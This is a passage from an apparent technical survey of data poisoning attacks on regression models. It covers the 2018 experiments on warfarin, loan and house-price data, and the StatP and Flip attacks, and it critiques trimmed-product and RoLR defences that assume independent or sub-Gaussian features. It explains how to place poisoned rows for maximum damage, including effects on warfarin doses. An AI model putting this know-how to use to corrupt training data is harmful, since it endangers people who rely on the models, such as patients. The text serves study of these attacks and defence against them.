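$$w-w_0=\frac{x_c\,(y_c-w_0x_c)}{S},$$

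which is the row's feature value times its distance from the clean line, divided by S. A row with a feature value of zero does nothing to the slope, and neither does a row on the clean line. The added error on the clean rows grows with the square of the shift.

Take the 100 clean rows from the first example, with a slope of 1, and let the attacker choose both values between −10 and 10:

| Attacker's row | Fitted slope | Added MSE on the clean rows |
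|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| (1, −10) | 0.89 | 0.012 |
| (10, −1) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| (10, −10) | 0 | 1 |

Moving the row from the middle of the range to the corner multiplies the damage by about 2,500.

The attack algorithm adjusts the poisoned rows in small steps, starting with copies of clean rows whose responses the attacker has flipped, so that high values become low and low values high. It trains the model, moves the first poisoned row in the direction that increases the damage fastest, brings any out-of-range values back within the allowed range, retrains the model, and goes on to the next row. It stops when another round does not noticeably increase the damage.

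*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks generally end at the edge of the allowed range. The attacker maximises a bowl-shaped function, which is highest at its rim. For OLS and ridge regression, this means the most damaging responses are at the limits of their range. The features affect the weights in a more complicated way, so their most damaging values can be inside the range. In the example, if the response had to stay above −10 but the feature had no limit, the attack would be strongest with a feature value of about 24 and weaker beyond it. Jagielski and colleagues likewise observe that the most damaging rows for LASSO are not always in the corners of the allowed range.

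The step-by-step search can also stop at rows that no small change makes more damaging, even when other rows would do much more damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the full problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tried a commercial solver on their version, and it could find the provably best attack only with a single poisoned row and at most two features of each type. Published damage figures are therefore lower bounds on what the same attacker could achieve, and a defence that withstands a published attack may still fail against better-chosen rows.

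### The first systematic experiments

Jagielski and colleagues did not invent attacks on linear regression. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, trace the idea to Mei and Zhu, who in 2015 looked for the smallest change to a training set that would make a learner arrive at weights of the attacker's choosing. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, credit Ma and co-authors with another early attack. What the 2018 study added was a comparison of attacks and defences across several models and real datasets:

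| Data | Response | Full dataset | Features after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on warfarin, a blood thinner | Weekly dose | 5,700 patients | 167 |
| Loans from the Lending Club platform | Interest rate | 887,383 loans | 89 |
| House sales | Sale price | 1,460 houses | 275 |

The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They attacked OLS, ridge regression, LASSO and elastic net, which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties. All features and responses lay between 0 and 1, and the poisoned rows had to stay within those limits. The poisoned share ε ranged from 4% to 20%. At 20%, the training set held about 117 poisoned rows and 467 clean ones.

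For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues adapted an older attack on classifiers by Xiao and co-authors, which replaces a response y with 1 − y and then adjusts only the features. They tried three changes to it: starting the responses at exactly 0 or 1, adjusting the responses along with the features, and measuring the damage on validation rows instead of training rows. No single combination was best everywhere. The largest improvement they report was for LASSO on house prices with a 20% share of poisoned rows, where the new attack raised the test MSE to 0.369, 6.83 times the older attack's 0.054, though the gap at 12% was wider, with 0.369 against 0.034.

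The largest rise in error, compared with models trained on clean data, was 155.7-fold. With prices scaled from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.369 corresponds to a typical error of about 60% of the whole price range. Always guessing 0.5 would give an MSE of at most 0.25. A valuation company would notice such a model as soon as it compared a few predictions with recent sales. About a hundred rows can do this much damage when the attacker doesn't care about being caught.

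The house data were probably easy to poison. They have 275 features and 467 clean training rows, so many weights, such as the one for houseboats, depend on only a few houses.

### Reading the dosage figures

Jagielski and colleagues also worked out what the attack would do to warfarin doses. At a poisoned share of 20%, the predicted doses changed by at least the following amounts:

| Share of patients | Change under LASSO | Change under ridge |
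|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

Under LASSO, doses changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. The paper's text says that doses changed "by an average of" 139.31% for half of the patients, but the figures are quantiles, so the average change among the worse-affected half must be higher. The text also calls 359% a maximum, although it is the smallest change in the worst-affected tenth. It highlights LASSO, but ridge regression did worse for the patients with the largest changes.

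A change of more than 100% must be an increase, unless the model predicts a negative dose, and too much warfarin causes bleeding. The paper lists the original doses and the changes separately, so its figures do not show which patients would be at risk. Patients on low doses probably account for many of the largest percentages, since an extra 22 mg a week is a 140% increase for someone on 15.5 mg and a 42% increase for someone on 52.5 mg.

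With a poisoned share of 8% instead of 20%, half of the patients still had their dose changed by about 75% or more. But even 8% would be hard for one contributor to supply. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that 59 contributors built the warfarin dataset, each providing 1.7% of it on average. About five average contributors would have to act together to reach 8%, and about twelve to reach 20%.

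### Why the loan model suffered less

The attacks affected the loan model much less. For LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate, the older attack produced an MSE of 0.027 and the best new one 0.0376. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a linear model fit the interest rates poorly, so the error was already high before the attack. They suggest that poisoned rows have more effect when the clean rows lie close to the line, because the attacker can then place the poisoned rows farther from them.

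Part of the difference comes from measuring the damage as a ratio. If an attack adds 0.02 to an MSE of 0.001, the MSE becomes 21 times as large, but if it adds the same amount to an MSE of 0.02, the MSE only doubles. A model that already fit poorly therefore looks more robust.

Scatter of the clean rows around the fitted line does not protect the weights, which qualifies the suggestion about distance. A theorem in the same paper shows that if every clean response were replaced with the OLS model's prediction, so that the clean rows lay exactly on the line, adding the same poisoned rows would produce exactly the same weights as adding them to the original data. This holds for both OLS and ridge regression. In the broker's example, losses scattered widely and the slope still fell by 14%.

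A poor fit can also protect a model by making the line flatter. When the features explain little, all predictions stay close to the average response. If that average is near 0.5, no response between 0 and 1 can be much more than 0.5 away from the line. When the features explain the response well, the attacker can put a response of 1 where the model predicts almost 0. The flatter line may have limited the attacks on the loan data, but that doesn't mean the loan prices were safe, since the broker profited from a shift that barely changed the overall error.

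Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern in logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their model of whether a US stock index would rise or fall was right 51% of the time on clean data, and poisoning reduced this by about one percentage point at most. Poisoning reduced the accuracy of a model for detecting counterfeit banknotes by up to 29 points. The stock model's small drop is not evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was already close to that of guessing.

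### Attacks that need little knowledge

The optimised attack requires the training data and takes up to seven minutes to run on the house data. Jagielski and colleagues also designed a statistical attack, StatP, that takes about a tenth of a second. The attacker estimates the means and covariances of the training data and draws random rows from a normal distribution with those values. He rounds every feature to 0 or 1, gets the model's prediction for the rounded row, and sets the response to whichever end of its range is farther from that prediction. He does not need to know the training rows, the weights or the type of regression the company uses.

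StatP usually did somewhat less damage than the optimised attack, but it did about as much against ridge regression on the warfarin and loan data, and 11% more against LASSO on the loan data. The derivatives suggest this result, because if the most harmful rows are usually in the corners, an attacker who puts rows there can skip the search and do nearly as much damage.

StatP's rows are similar in distribution to the training data, as Jagielski and colleagues describe them, only until their values are rounded to zero or one. A feature with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, has a standard deviation of about 0.5 after rounding. Müller and colleagues accordingly describe the poisoned rows as a few isolated clusters, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that defences that reject extreme values can detect them. The rows are harder to spot in mostly categorical data,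 where most columns contain only zeros and ones anyway.

Isolated corners also make StatP weak against flexible models. A straight line has to tilt everywhere to get closer to poisoned rows in a far corner, whereas a neural network can fit those rows and the clean ones separately. Müller and colleagues designed the Flip attack to avoid this problem. The attacker takes a small dataset of the same kind, picks the rows whose responses are closest to either end of the range, and moves each response to the opposite end without changing the features. The poisoned rows then have very different responses from clean rows with nearly the same feature values, so no model can fit both.

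At a 2% share of the warfarin data, roughly what one average contributor supplies, Flip raised the median prediction error by 29% across seven types of model. The proportion of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about 21%. The exception was Huber regression, whose error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression gives large residuals less influence than OLS does, and it was designed for the kind of corruption Flip causes, where responses are corrupted but features keep ordinary values.

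In the black-box attacks described earlier, the attacker designs his rows on substitute data. To see how well such rows transfer to the real table, Jagielski and colleagues divided the MSE they caused by the MSE after an attack designed on the real training data:

| Data | Optimised attack, LASSO | Optimised attack, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
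| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Houses | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In most cases the attacker lost little or nothing by not having the real rows, because the harmful directions depend on the covariances and the slope, which two samples from the same population largely share. The values well above 1 also confirm that the search gets stuck. An attacker with the real data could have used the transferred rows too, so his own search had missed rows that did up to 78% more damage. The attack failed to transfer for ridge regression on house prices, where the value was 0.48, and the researchers could not explain why.

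Wen and colleagues prefer to call this a "grey-box" attack rather than a black-box one, because the attacker still has data from the same distribution. A broker who has only another lender's loan records may do worse.

### Later attacks

Much of the later work tries to find more harmful rows. Wen and colleagues changed the outer objective to the error on the clean and poisoned rows together, so that the attack accounts for earlier poisoned rows when it chooses a new one. They report larger errors than the 2018 attack at the same share of poisoned rows. Their objective has a weakness because it includes the errors on the poisoned rows. For a line through the origin, a row at x = 0 can raise the combined error by any amount without changing the slope.

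Şuvak and co-authors replaced the training step with the equation and solved the resulting problem with a general-purpose solver. Their attack beat the gradient search in almost all cases, but it left categories such as a house's neighbourhood unchanged. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues built on this attack by switching each poisoned row to the categories that raise the error most, which increased the MSE on the house and warfarin data by about 1 to 9%. With a weaker ridge penalty on the house data, the MSE on the training rows rose by 22 to 36%.

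With 20 poisoned rows for every 100 clean ones, the stronger attack of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues produced a test MSE of about 0.03 on house prices, less than a tenth of the 0.369 behind the 155.7-fold rise from 2018. They attacked ridge regression instead of LASSO, used fewer training rows and kept the poisoned responses fixed. The damage evidently depends on such choices at least as much as on the quality of the search.

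Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose the penalty strength, λ, using clean data, whereas a real analyst would choose it using the poisoned table. Costa and colleagues describe work from 2021 on logistic regression in which λ could adjust to the attack. As the number of poisoned rows increased, λ grew and pulled the weights towards zero. Experiments with a fixed λ may therefore overstate the damage to an analyst who retunes λ after the attack.

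Other studies restrict the attacker or change the attack's aim. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) includes an attack that can only alter the responses of real rows, within a fixed budget, and finds that it still harms predictions on separate test data. In 2021 work reviewed by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, Li, Lai and Cui push chosen weights in a chosen direction, which is closer to what the broker wants. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies lines that predict a number's rank in a sorted list from its value. It proves that in a relaxed version of the problem, the best attack always uses the whole budget.

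Müller and colleagues note that the matrix step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for a neural network with millions of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead estimated the derivative from a shortened training run and used it to attack neural networks that predict numbers. They also gave the attacker a second objective, avoiding detection, which keeps the poisoned rows closer to the clean data.

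Costa and colleagues are unusual in also calculating an upper limit on the damage. A defender can use such a limit, because a successful attack only establishes a minimum for the worst possible damage. They attacked logistic regression on eight datasets with γ between 0.05 and 0.20, choosing the features of the poisoned rows and keeping the labels fixed. The solver had an hour per run and never proved that it had found the best attack. But their reformulation showed that the worst possible loss on the clean training rows was at most 4 to 78% above the loss from the best attack found, depending on the dataset and the number of poisoned rows.

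Some datasets were much more vulnerable than others. At γ = 0.05, a spam filter lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, while a breast cancer model lost 1.4. Costa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how confidently the clean model classified its cases and how unusual the feature combinations available to the attacker were. They did not measure these effects, and they found no general rule for predicting which datasets are vulnerable.

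## Independent features: what the assumption does and why real data break it

In the first example, one row at (10, −10) cancelled 100 clean rows because the product of its feature value and its response was −100. A defender can therefore multiply each row's feature value by its response and leave out the results that are largest in absolute value. *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) builds a regression method on this idea and proves that it withstands an attacker who can write whole rows. The proof requires the clean features to be independent, but features in tables of loans, patients or houses rarely are.

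### The trimmed inner product

The method is meant for sparse regression, where a table has d features but only k of them have nonzero weights. A typical task is to find the few genetic markers of a disease among thousands of candidates. The analyst has n clean rows and up to n₁ corrupted ones, and does not know which are which. For each feature, he does the following:

1. Multiply the feature's value by the response in every row.
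2. Drop the n₁ products that are largest in size, whether positive or negative.
3. Add up the rest.

The sum is the trimmed inner product of the feature and the response, which is the feature's score. Without fitting a model, the analyst keeps the k features with the largest scores in absolute value, uses those scores as their weights, and sets every other weight to zero.

With n₁ = 1, this removes the row at (10, −10). The remaining products add up to 100, and dividing by the 100 clean rows gives the true slope of 1, whereas OLS gave zero.

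An attacker who knows the method will choose smaller products. Suppose every clean row has x = 1 or x = −1 and a product of 1. The attacker adds ten rows at (1, −0.99). Dropping the ten largest products now removes ten clean rows and none of his, so the sum falls to 90 − 9.9 = 80.1 and the slope to 0.80. He can hardly do better, because a poisoned product is kept only if it is no larger than the clean products dropped in its place. The total shift is therefore at most 2n₁ times the largest clean product. OLS has no such limit, and ten copies of (10, −10) moved its slope to −0.82.

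Trimming introduces error even when no data are poisoned. If a single normally distributed feature determines the response, the largest tenth of the products of feature and response makes up 44% of their sum, so dropping it shrinks the estimated weight by almost half.

Because the analyst trims each feature separately, he can drop different rows for different features. Chen and colleagues use this to handle a harsher kind of corruption, in which the attacker may alter a limited number of entries in each column, in any rows he chooses. If 1% of the entries in each of 275 columns are wrong and the errors fall in unrelated rows, only about 6% of the rows are fully intact, so a method that keeps or discards whole rows has few clean rows to use.

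Chen and colleagues gave up fitting because, as they prove, a single corrupted row can make a broad class of methods, including LASSO and its variants with robust losses such as Huber's, select the wrong features. The attacker picks as many useless features as there are useful ones. In the corrupted row, he sets the useful features to zero, gives the chosen useless ones huge values, and sets the response to what those useless features would predict if they had the true weights. Any model that uses only the useful features then has a huge residual on that row, so these methods select a wrong model that fits it.

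### The guarantee

Let ‖w‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise when every feature has variance 1. With high probability, the estimated weights ŵ satisfy

$$\|\hat w-w\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\|w\|^2+\sigma^2}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}+\gamma\sqrt{k}\,\log d\right),$$

where γ is the poisoning ratio n₁/n and ≲ means "at most a constant times". The first term in the large brackets is sampling error, which more data reduces. The other is the effect of the corruption, which stays the same however many rows the analyst collects, as long as γ does.

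The method also picks exactly the right features if none of the k weights is too small, there are enough rows, and

$$\gamma\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}\,\log d},$$

with a somewhat lower limit when the noise is strong. For ten useful features among 4,000, the right-hand side is 3.8%. The proof leaves the constant open, so this is only a rough indication of the scale. The analyst does not need to know n₁ exactly, since any upper bound will do, but a generous bound makes the estimate less accurate. If he sets k too high, he gets the useful features along with some useless ones.

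The factor √k comes from judging each feature alone. The contributions of all the other features act as noise in each feature's score, so useful features are harder to detect when there are many of them. The bound contains ‖w‖ for the same reason, and an error proportional to the weights remains even if the clean rows lie exactly on the model (σ = 0).

Later work treats this as the method's main weakness. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2016) objects that the method tolerates less corruption as the number of features in use grows, approaching none, and that it may not recover the exact weights even with unlimited data and very little corruption. That paper's own method recovers them, but only when the attacker cannot alter the features.

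Chen and colleagues simulated 1,600 clean rows with 4,000 features, ten of them useful. The poisoned rows had moderate values of the useful features, three standard deviations from the mean, and responses of the wrong sign. The attacker filled the other columns to support a false model. The trimmed method found more of the useful features than LASSO or a variant of LASSO designed for corrupted responses, both of which returned weights near zero once outliers passed about 4%. The researchers drew the clean features independently from a normal distribution, so the simulations tested the method under conditions where its assumption holds.

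### What independence does

The exact assumption is that the entries of the clean feature matrix are independent draws with mean zero, variance 1/n and sub-Gaussian tails. To see what independence contributes, leave out the poison and the trimming, and scale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. The score of feature j is then its average product with the response. Since the response is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise, a large sample gives

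$$h_j\;\approx\;w_j+\sum_{i\neq j}\rho_{ij}\,w_i,$$

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j. The score is the feature's own weight plus the weight of every other feature times its correlation with feature j. Independence makes all these correlations zero and leaves only the weight.

Take three features with true weights 1, 1 and 0. Features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, and feature 3 has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. The scores are

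$$h_1=1,\qquad h_2=1,\qquad h_3=0+0.7+0.7=1.4.$$

The method picks the useless feature first. If k = 2, it then picks feature 1 or 2, depending on sampling error, and leaves out the other. This happens without any poisoning, and more data does not help because these are the scores in an infinite sample.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants. For someone looking for the genes that cause a disease, picking feature 3 is already a failure. For someone who only wants predictions, feature 3 is a good stand-in for the missing feature, and the larger problem is using scores as weights. If the method keeps features 1 and 3 with weights 1 and 1.4, and there is no noise, the MSE is 1.00, half the variance of the response. OLS on the same two features has an MSE of 0.04. Keeping all three features raises the scores' MSE to 1.96, barely better than always predicting the average, because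 feature 3 then double-counts the other two.

In this calculation the features only need to be isotropic, meaning uncorrelated with equal variance. In *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018) also use the fact that the average product of features and response equals the weights when the features' covariance matrix is the identity. Once the analyst trims, zero correlation is no longer enough. Suppose features 1 and 2 are equal in 90% of the rows, at 1 or −1, and have opposite signs in the other 10%, at 3 and −3. Their product is 1 in the first group and −9 in the second, so their correlation is zero. Let the response equal feature 1. For each feature, dropping the tenth of its products with the response that are largest in absolute value removes exactly the rows in which the two features differ. The features are identical in the remaining rows, so the useless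 feature gets the same score as the useful one. Independence rules this out, and Chen and colleagues rely on it when they bound the contribution of the other features.

### The variance of 1/n

Liu and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, object that Chen and colleagues assume both independence and "vanishing variance". They make the same objection to a robust version of logistic regression. An earlier version of their paper, *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, calls the two assumptions together "extremely strong". Taken literally, a variance of 1/n would mean that houses become more alike as the table of sales grows, which would be absurd.

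The 1/n variance is only a choice of units, and Chen and colleagues remark that the factor "is simply for normalization". If a feature has variance 1, its squared values add up to about n over n rows. Dividing the column by √n gives it a variance of 1/n and a length of about 1, and turns sums of products into averages. The analyst also divides the responses by √n, so the weights do not change. With 100 rows, for example, feature values of 1 and −1 become 0.1 and −0.1. Any table whose features have finite variance can be rescaled this way, so the objection about variance fails, though the objection to independence still stands.

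The definition does require every feature to have the same variance. An analyst can try to meet this requirement by dividing each column by its standard deviation, but must estimate that standard deviation from data that may be poisoned. Suppose an attacker adds one row to 100 clean ones, with a value of 1,000 for a useful feature and a response of 0. The product of these two values is zero, so trimming never removes the row. But the row raises the column's standard deviation from 1 to about 100. After scaling, the feature's score is about a hundredth of what it should be, so the method discards the feature.

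### Why real tables fail

Many features in a real table measure nearly the same thing. Houses with more floor area have more rooms, and borrowers with larger loans pay off more principal. Correlations of 0.7, as in the example, are not unusual.

Categories create further dependence through the way analysts code them. A regression needs numbers, so an analyst turns a feature such as "type of area" into one column per category, with a 1 for rows in the category and a 0 for the rest. This is one-hot coding. A house in a suburb cannot also be in a city centre, so a 1 in one column forces a 0 in the others. For two categories with shares p and q, the correlation between their columns is

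$$-\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}.$$

With shares of 0.6 and 0.3 it is about −0.80.

Suppose that 60% of houses are in suburbs, 30% in cities and 10% in villages, and that suburban houses cost 1 unit more than the others, which all cost the same. City houses cost less than average, so the city column has a large negative score even though city and village houses cost the same. If the analyst scales the three columns and uses all three scores as weights, the model predicts a gap of 1.86 between suburbs and cities, almost twice the true gap. It also predicts different prices for cities and villages.

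The strong correlations come from categories that cover a large share of the rows. But if 25 neighbourhoods are equally common, the correlation between any two of their columns is only −0.04.

One-hot coding produced most of the columns in two of the three datasets that Jagielski and colleagues attacked. It expanded the warfarin data from 67 features to 167 and the house data from 81 to 275, but the loan data only from 75 to 89.

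### A 63,087-fold increase in error

Jagielski and colleagues tested their own implementation of the trimmed method as a defence on these datasets. They let it keep between one and nine features and reported the best result, but the MSE was still up to 63,087 times that of a model with no defence. They left the method out of their graphs because its results varied so much, and blamed its assumptions of sub-Gaussian features and an identity covariance matrix.

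A 63,087-fold rise in squared error means that the typical error grew about 250-fold. If the undefended model had an MSE of 0.001, the defended one would have had an MSE of 63, on responses that all lie between 0 and 1. Its typical error would be about eight times that range. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 would have kept the MSE below 1. The method can fail completely on such data, but the rise is this large partly because the predictions were not limited.

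Correlation alone probably does not explain an error this large. With nine features on the same scale, double counting can make predictions at most about nine times too large. The scaling step may have added to the error. Jagielski and colleagues removed the assumption of equal variances by estimating each feature's scale with the trimmed inner product. This sensibly protects against the row at 1,000, but it can badly underestimate the scale of a rare category. For example, if a 0/1 column has 40 ones in 1,000 rows and the analyst trims the 100 largest products, he drops all the ones when he multiplies the column by itself, and the estimated variance is zero. If he subtracts the column's mean first, he estimates a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.20. A house in that category then gets a scaled value of 24 instead of 5, and any error in the weight has five times the effect on its predicted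 price.

The test also fell outside the method's guarantee in other ways. The attacks went up to γ = 0.25, while the bound for nine useful features among 275 is about 0.06 if the constant is 1. Chen and colleagues designed the method to find a few useful features among many, but a house price may depend a little on dozens of them. The result is good evidence against using the method on ordinary tabular data, but it does not show how much of the failure comes from dependence between features.

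The method can still do better than no defence when features are dependent. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* tested it on artificial tables with 400 features, which were correlated because they were all combinations of at most a few dozen hidden factors. The method predicted better than undefended OLS on these tables, though much worse than the paper's own method. The hidden factors were normally distributed and of similar strength, so the tables had no rare or dominant categories.

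### Removing the correlations first

An obvious reply is that the analyst can correct for the correlations. If h is the list of scores and Σ the covariance matrix of the features, the weights are

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}h.$$

In the three-feature example, this recovers the weights 1, 1 and 0 from the scores 1, 1 and 1.4. With untrimmed scores and the ordinary covariance matrix, it is the formula for OLS.

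The covariance matrix has to be robust too, because an attacker who writes whole rows can also change the covariances. With one feature, the matrix contains a single number, the average of x². In the first example, trimming gives a score of 100 before dividing by the number of rows. But the row at (10, −10) is still in the sum of x², which is 200, so the corrected slope is 100/200 = 0.5 and half of the attack's effect remains. Jagielski and colleagues left this problem aside, writing that removing the correlations "would require a robust matrix inversion".

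Covariances can be trimmed in the same way, by multiplying two features together in every row and dropping the largest products. *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) uses trimmed products in LASSO and the Dantzig selector, two methods for sparse regression. *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, Lin and Yang, 2015) uses them in elastic net. *Robust Online Covariance and Sparse Precision Estimation Under Arbitrary Data Corruption* (2023) trims the products as data arrive and then estimates the inverse covariance matrix, assuming that most of its entries are zero.

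Trimming each pair of features separately creates a new problem. OLS calculates the scores and the covariances from the same rows, so their sampling errors match and largely cancel. Trimmed scores and covariances come from different rows for every pair, and small mismatches can have large effects. Suppose the analyst has the right scores in the three-feature example but slightly misestimates the two correlations of 0.7:

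| Estimated correlation | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.71 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 2.44 |

An error of 0.01 is enough to reverse the signs of both real effects. The sampling error of such a correlation is larger, about 0.016, even with 1,000 clean rows of normally distributed data. At 0.71 the matrix cannot be a covariance matrix, because it implies that some combination of the three features has a negative variance. Liu, Lin and Yang acknowledge that their trimmed matrix can have this defect. The usual way of fitting the model is then not guaranteed to find the best solution, so they limit the total size of the weights and prove that their algorithm still ends up close enough.

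Their theorem also shows how much tolerance the correction costs. The poisoning ratio may be at most about

$$\gamma\;\lesssim\;\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{k\log d},$$

where λ_min is the smallest variance of any combination of the features, with the squared coefficients adding up to 1. The limit falls with k instead of √k, so for ten useful features among 4,000 it drops from 3.8% to 1.2% even if the features are uncorrelated. Correlation lowers it further. The three features in the example have λ_min = 0.01, because feature 3 is almost a combination of the other two. A table with the same λ_min would tolerate about one poisoned row per 8,000 clean ones. With a complete set of one-hot columns, λ_min is zero, since the columns always add up to 1. The analyst has to drop one column per category before the theorem applies at all.

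In experiments, the correction did better than the theorem guarantees. Liu, Lin and Yang repeated the simulation of Chen and colleagues with less noise and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of features. Using the trimmed covariance matrix, they found all ten useful features with up to 90 outliers added to the 1,600 clean rows, or γ ≈ 0.056. At γ = 0.25 they found almost none. When the features were independent, the version that assumed an identity matrix did best, so estimating correlations that do not exist also hurts performance.

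The identity assumption fails in the correlated case. Suppose seven of the ten weights are 1 and three are −1, so they add up to 4. Every useless feature then scores 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The three features with negative weights score only 1.0, with the wrong sign, so all 3,990 useless features rank ahead of them.

A correlation of 0.4 still leaves λ_min at 0.6, which is mild compared with what one-hot coding produces, so we can infer little about house prices from these results. Analysts also don't have a ready-made solution for estimating covariances robustly. The method of Liu, Shen and colleagues can handle an unknown covariance matrix only if most of its entries are zero, and researchers were still proving new error bounds in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (2026).

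Methods that fit a model and drop badly fitting rows can avoid part of this difficulty. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) points out that its estimator gives equivalent results whether or not the analyst removes the correlations first, because a row's fit depends on the predicted response and not on how much each feature contributes to it. That holds when the attacker changes only responses. To handle corrupted features, the paper's method first filters the rows until their covariance matrix is close to the identity, which again assumes the covariances of the clean data are known.

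## Sub-Gaussian data: what the assumption does and how heavy tails break it

Chen and colleagues' proof for the trimmed inner product assumes that the clean features are sub-Gaussian, in addition to assuming independence, because trimming limits the damage only when the clean products are small. Many robust methods also rely on the sub-Gaussian assumption, which amounts of money often violate.

### The definition

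A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if there is a constant K such that

$$P(|X|>t)\;\le\;2e^{-t^2/K^2}\qquad\text{for every } t\ge 0.$$

The probability of extreme values then falls at least as fast as it does for some normal distribution. *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014) uses an equivalent condition on the moments of X, and *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Wang, 2022) uses one on the average of $e^{\lambda X}$. Each version implies the others with a different K. A row of features is sub-Gaussian if the condition holds, with the same K, for every weighted sum of the features in which the squared weights add up to 1.

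Normal variables and variables with a fixed range are sub-Gaussian. Exponential, lognormal and Pareto variables do not meet the definition for any K. A sub-Gaussian variable can still cause trouble when K is far larger than its standard deviation. The houseboat column from the valuation example is sub-Gaussian because it contains only zeros and ones, but just 20 of its 100,000 rows are ones, so each houseboat lies 71 standard deviations from the mean. Error bounds get worse as K grows relative to the standard deviation, so they guarantee little for such a column.

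The sub-Gaussian assumption can apply to the features or to the noise in the response, and papers sometimes confuse the two. The abstract of *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* lists "sub-Gaussian noise with low variance" among the strong assumptions of earlier work, but the introduction gives sub-Gaussian features as the problem. The introduction is correct about Chen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, who assume sub-Gaussian features. The paper's own method drops that assumption, but its model still has normally distributed noise in the response.

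Heavy-tailed noise gives some clean rows large residuals, so an attacker can hide corrupted responses among them. Heavy-tailed features give some clean rows high leverage, so the attacker can also hide corrupted high-leverage rows among them.

### A robust logistic regression

Feng and colleagues' method, RoLR, shows what a defender can do with sub-Gaussian features. Here the label y is 1 or −1, such as default or repayment, and the probability of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{-\langle w,x\rangle})$, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. There are n clean rows and up to n₁ poisoned ones, d features, and a true weight vector of length 1. The analyst proceeds in three steps:

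1. Delete every row whose length, the square root of its summed squared feature values, is at least $T=4\sqrt{(\ln d+\ln n)/n}$.
2. For any candidate weights, multiply each row's label by its weighted sum, and add up the n smallest products.
3. Choose the candidate of length at most 1 with the largest total.

The method thus solves

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y\langle w,x\rangle\,\big]_{(i)},$$

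where (i) marks the i-th smallest product. Feng and colleagues turn this into a linear program, which a standard solver handles quickly even with very many variables.

The products measure how well the labels agree with a candidate. Leaving out the n₁ largest products stops an attacker from promoting false weights with a few rows that strongly support them. Rows that contradict the true weights have negative products, so they stay in the total, and only the size cutoff limits how much each can subtract. The cutoff depends on the sub-Gaussian assumption, under which clean values almost never exceed a known size.

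For noiseless data with far more rows than features, Feng and colleagues derive the bound

$$\|\hat w-w\|\;\lesssim\;3.54\,\gamma.$$

Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is informative up to γ = 0.56, a poisoned share of 36%, which the paper calls the breakdown point. A stricter standard is that the method should beat setting all weights to zero, which has an error of 1. The bound meets that standard only up to γ = 0.28, a poisoned share of 22%.

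In simulations with 1,000 clean rows and 20 features, ordinary logistic regression had an error of about 1.3 for γ of 0.3 and above, while RoLR's error was around 0.5 even at γ = 0.8. Without poison, RoLR's error was 0.13, compared with 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression. The attacker gave the poisoned rows random feature values between −10 and 10 and labels opposite to the true model's, but did not adapt the rows to the cutoff.

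### Three problems with the guarantee

Feng and colleagues' definition of a sub-Gaussian table allows any covariance matrix, although *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* describes them as assuming independent features. But in one step of their proof, they take the candidate whose predictions agree best with the labels to be the one closest to the true weights, which is true only for isotropic features. With correlated normal features, the candidate that agrees best points in the direction of Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, instead of w. In the earlier example with weights proportional to 1, 1 and 0, the method would return weights proportional to 1, 1 and 1.4, an error of 0.76 even without poisoned data.

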